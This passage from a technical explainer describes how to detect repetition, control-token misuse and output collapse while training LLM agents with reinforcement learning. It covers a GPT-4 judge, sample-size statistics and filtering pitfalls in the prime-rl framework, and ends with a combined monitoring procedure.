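When the *TrimR* detector finds a loop in the model's reasoning, the software inserts a message to tell the model that it has thought long enough and should answer. If the loop is in the final answer, the software forces an end-of-sequence token. In reinforcement learning, the update would have to leave out the inserted message and the forced token, because the model did not choose them. A forced ending could also cut off an open tool call, and a count of marker errors would then include an error that the software caused.

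### Sorting turns by their control tokens

Hao and colleagues give definitions of their four output states that a short program can largely apply. One workable order of checks is:

1. If the turn reached the length limit, record it as truncated, which is a fifth category.
2. If the turn contains nothing except control tokens, record it as collapsed.
3. If the turn contains tool-call markers, check that they form matching pairs, that each pair encloses a valid call, and that no other marker is out of place. Record a healthy tool call if all of this holds and polluted text otherwise.
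4. If the turn contains no tool-call markers, record a healthy response if it ends with the end-of-turn marker and has no stray markers. Otherwise, record polluted text.

Some cases must be decided in advance. A call with correct markers but a missing comma is a syntax error rather than a misused control token, so it should be counted separately. Hao and colleagues list added thinking markers as pollution, but a model trained to reason between such markers should be allowed to use them. The definition of a healthy response also requires coherent prose, which this program cannot judge.

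The program should examine the token IDs that the model produced, not the decoded text. Software often removes special tokens when it converts output to text, so a turn with only an end-of-turn marker becomes an empty string. A model can also spell out a marker in ordinary tokens, which looks identical as text but is a different error. If the program examines the output only after a parser has repaired it, it will miss some malformed calls, as in *Arctic-SWE*.

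Some training software already keeps the original token IDs. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, in the documentation for the open training framework prime-rl, describes a component that adds each new turn to the exact tokens of earlier turns instead of rebuilding the conversation. If part of the history changes, for example because a chat template deleted earlier reasoning, the framework starts a new training sample. An attempt with five steps normally produces one sample, but if the history changes at the fourth step, it produces two. A rise in the number of samples per attempt could therefore reveal a template error. Agents that summarise their history or hand work to other agents also produce extra samples, so the number is useful mainly for agents that do neither.

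The table compares how three of these detectors would handle five outputs.

| Output | Duplicate sentences | Compression of the tail | Control-token check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of a sentence, then a valid click | Detected | Missed, too short | Missed |
| A sentence repeated up to a limit of 30,000 characters | Detected | Detected | Recorded as truncated |
| An opening tool-call marker, then the end of the turn | Missed | Missed | Detected |
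| Nonsense without repetition or stray markers | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A balance correctly checked twice | False alarm if calls count | No alarm | No alarm |

### A language model as judge

Nonsense without repetition needs a reader, and a language model can do some of the reading. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem and an agent's response and asked for a score from 0 to 10:

| Score | Meaning |
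|---|---|
| 0 | Clean and coherent |
| 2.5 | Mild repetition or filler |
| 5 | Nonsense or repetition that makes the response less useful |
| 7.5 | Severe degeneration |
| 10 | Almost entirely garbage or loops |

The prompt tells GPT-4 not to penalise a short, necessary restatement or repetition that the task requires. A judge could therefore recognise that the second balance check is useful, which an exact count cannot do.

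A single score cannot show which fault has become more common, because a 5 could mean repetition, nonsense or filler. A separate score for each fault would be more useful for monitoring. The prompt also includes an instruction for GPT-4 to penalise actions that conflict with what the agent has observed. The prompt template has places only for the problem and the response, so GPT-4 can check for these conflicts only if the problem text includes the observations.

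Cost is the main obstacle to grading every step. A WebShop attempt can have ten steps, so 1,024 attempts could require 10,240 calls to the judge at each checkpoint. Grading a random sample of a few hundred steps is more practical. Scores can drift if the provider updates the judge, but developers could detect this by regrading the same old samples each time. To test whether the judge lowers scores for repetition, they could insert duplicate sentences into good responses and see how much the scores change.

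### How many attempts to count

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of attempts, a count over *N* independent attempts has a 95 per cent margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If the true rate is 5 per cent, the margin of error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,024 attempts and 3.8 points with 128. With only 128 attempts, an observed rise from 5 to 8 per cent could easily be chance.

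Attempts at the same task are not independent. If a certain request tends to make the agent repeat itself, several of the eight attempts at it will probably contain repetition, and the later ones add little information. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, *N* attempts are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table shows the effect for a true rate of 5 per cent:

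| Sample | Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent attempts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tasks, one attempt each | – | 1,024 | 1.3 points |
| 128 tasks, eight attempts each | 0.2 | 427 | 2.1 points |
| 128 tasks, eight attempts each | 0.5 | 228 | 2.8 points |
| 128 tasks, eight attempts each | 1 | 128 | 3.8 points |

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an alarm goes off whenever a rate exceeds the top of its 95 per cent range, a healthy run will set it off in about 2.5 per cent of checks. Over 300 steps, that is seven or eight false alarms for each detector. Requiring two high readings in a row reduces the expected number to about 0.2, if the readings are independent.

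Waiting for a second reading would have done little harm in Luo and colleagues' runs, where the change took about 30 steps. In *Maco-RL*, however, rejected calls spread within two steps, so an alarm for malformed calls may have to go off after a single reading if the rise is large.

### Filters in training software

Versions of prime-rl have included filters for gibberish and repetition. By default, these filters only recorded the attempts they flagged, so training still used them. Software can also drop a flagged attempt or lower its reward, but it must lower the reward before calculating advantages. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1, and one of the four contains a loop. If the software subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread, which is prime-rl's default, each success has an advantage of +0.5. If it first lowers the looping attempt's reward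 to 0, that attempt's advantage becomes −0.375. If it lowers the reward only afterward, the advantage stays at +0.5 and the penalty has no effect.

Prime Intellect's documentation gives example thresholds for a different kind of filter, which rejects a whole group of attempts if every advantage lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The framework then samples again to fill the batch. By default, it also removes tokens with an advantage of exactly zero before sending a batch to the component that updates the model.

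These filters can hide a collapse if the monitor measures only the data left after filtering. Suppose a batch has 100 groups of eight attempts. In 60 groups, every attempt has collapsed and received zero reward. The other 40 groups each have two collapsed attempts and a mixture of rewards. The true collapse rate is 70 per cent, but the filter removes the 60 uniform groups, so the monitor reports 25 per cent.

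A guide to prime-rl's settings on SkillsMP describes an option that saves each sequence's token IDs, reward and entropy to a file, which makes control tokens easy to count. But the part of the software that updates the model writes the file, so attempts that earlier filters removed would be missing. Developers who use the file for monitoring can avoid this by turning off the zero-advantage filter or saving the attempts earlier.

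### A monitoring procedure

These methods can be combined into one procedure. It is a synthesis, and none of the studies discussed here tested it as a whole.

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks and sample new attempts at them at regular intervals, always at the temperature used in training. A lower temperature can hide unlikely text and make loops more common.
2. Save the raw token IDs before any parser, filter or template changes them.
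3. Run the cheap counts on every attempt, including those from ordinary training batches. Count prose separately from tool calls, and leave out text that the tools returned.
4. Log each rate separately for attempts that earned a reward and attempts that did not.
5. Compare the rates with a baseline from early training, taken after the agent has learned the required format.
6. When an alarm goes off, read a random sample of flagged attempts and another of unflagged ones.

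Tracking repetition separately for successful and failed attempts avoids mistaking a fall in the success rate for a rise in repetition. Suppose repetition occurs in 2 per cent of successes and 12 per cent of failures. If the success rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent, repetition among all attempts rises from 4 to 9 per cent, although the rate within each group hasn't changed. A rise among successful attempts is more worrying because the next update will reinforce them.

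The baseline has its own sampling error. With 1,024 independent attempts in each sample and a rate near 5 per cent, the difference between two samples has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Averaging the baseline over several early checkpoints makes it more precise.

Reading a sample of the flagged attempts shows whether the repetition is a fault. If 15 of 20 contain useful repeated calls, the detector needs a better rule for tool calls. If the repetition is a fault, changes in the likelihood of correct attempts or in extreme probability ratios can help narrow down the cause. Prime Intellect also describes logging the mismatch between the sampling and training software by the age of the sampled tokens. Any mismatch on tokens from the current version of the model must come from the software's arithmetic, since the model has not changed.

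Li and colleagues do not report how often the duplication ratio rises in healthy runs, or how long before a fall in reward it rises in runs that collapse. Developers could estimate both by running the detectors on saved attempts from old runs of each kind. They would need many runs for a reliable estimate. If a detector raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the proportion of healthy runs with a false alarm would still be 26 per cent.
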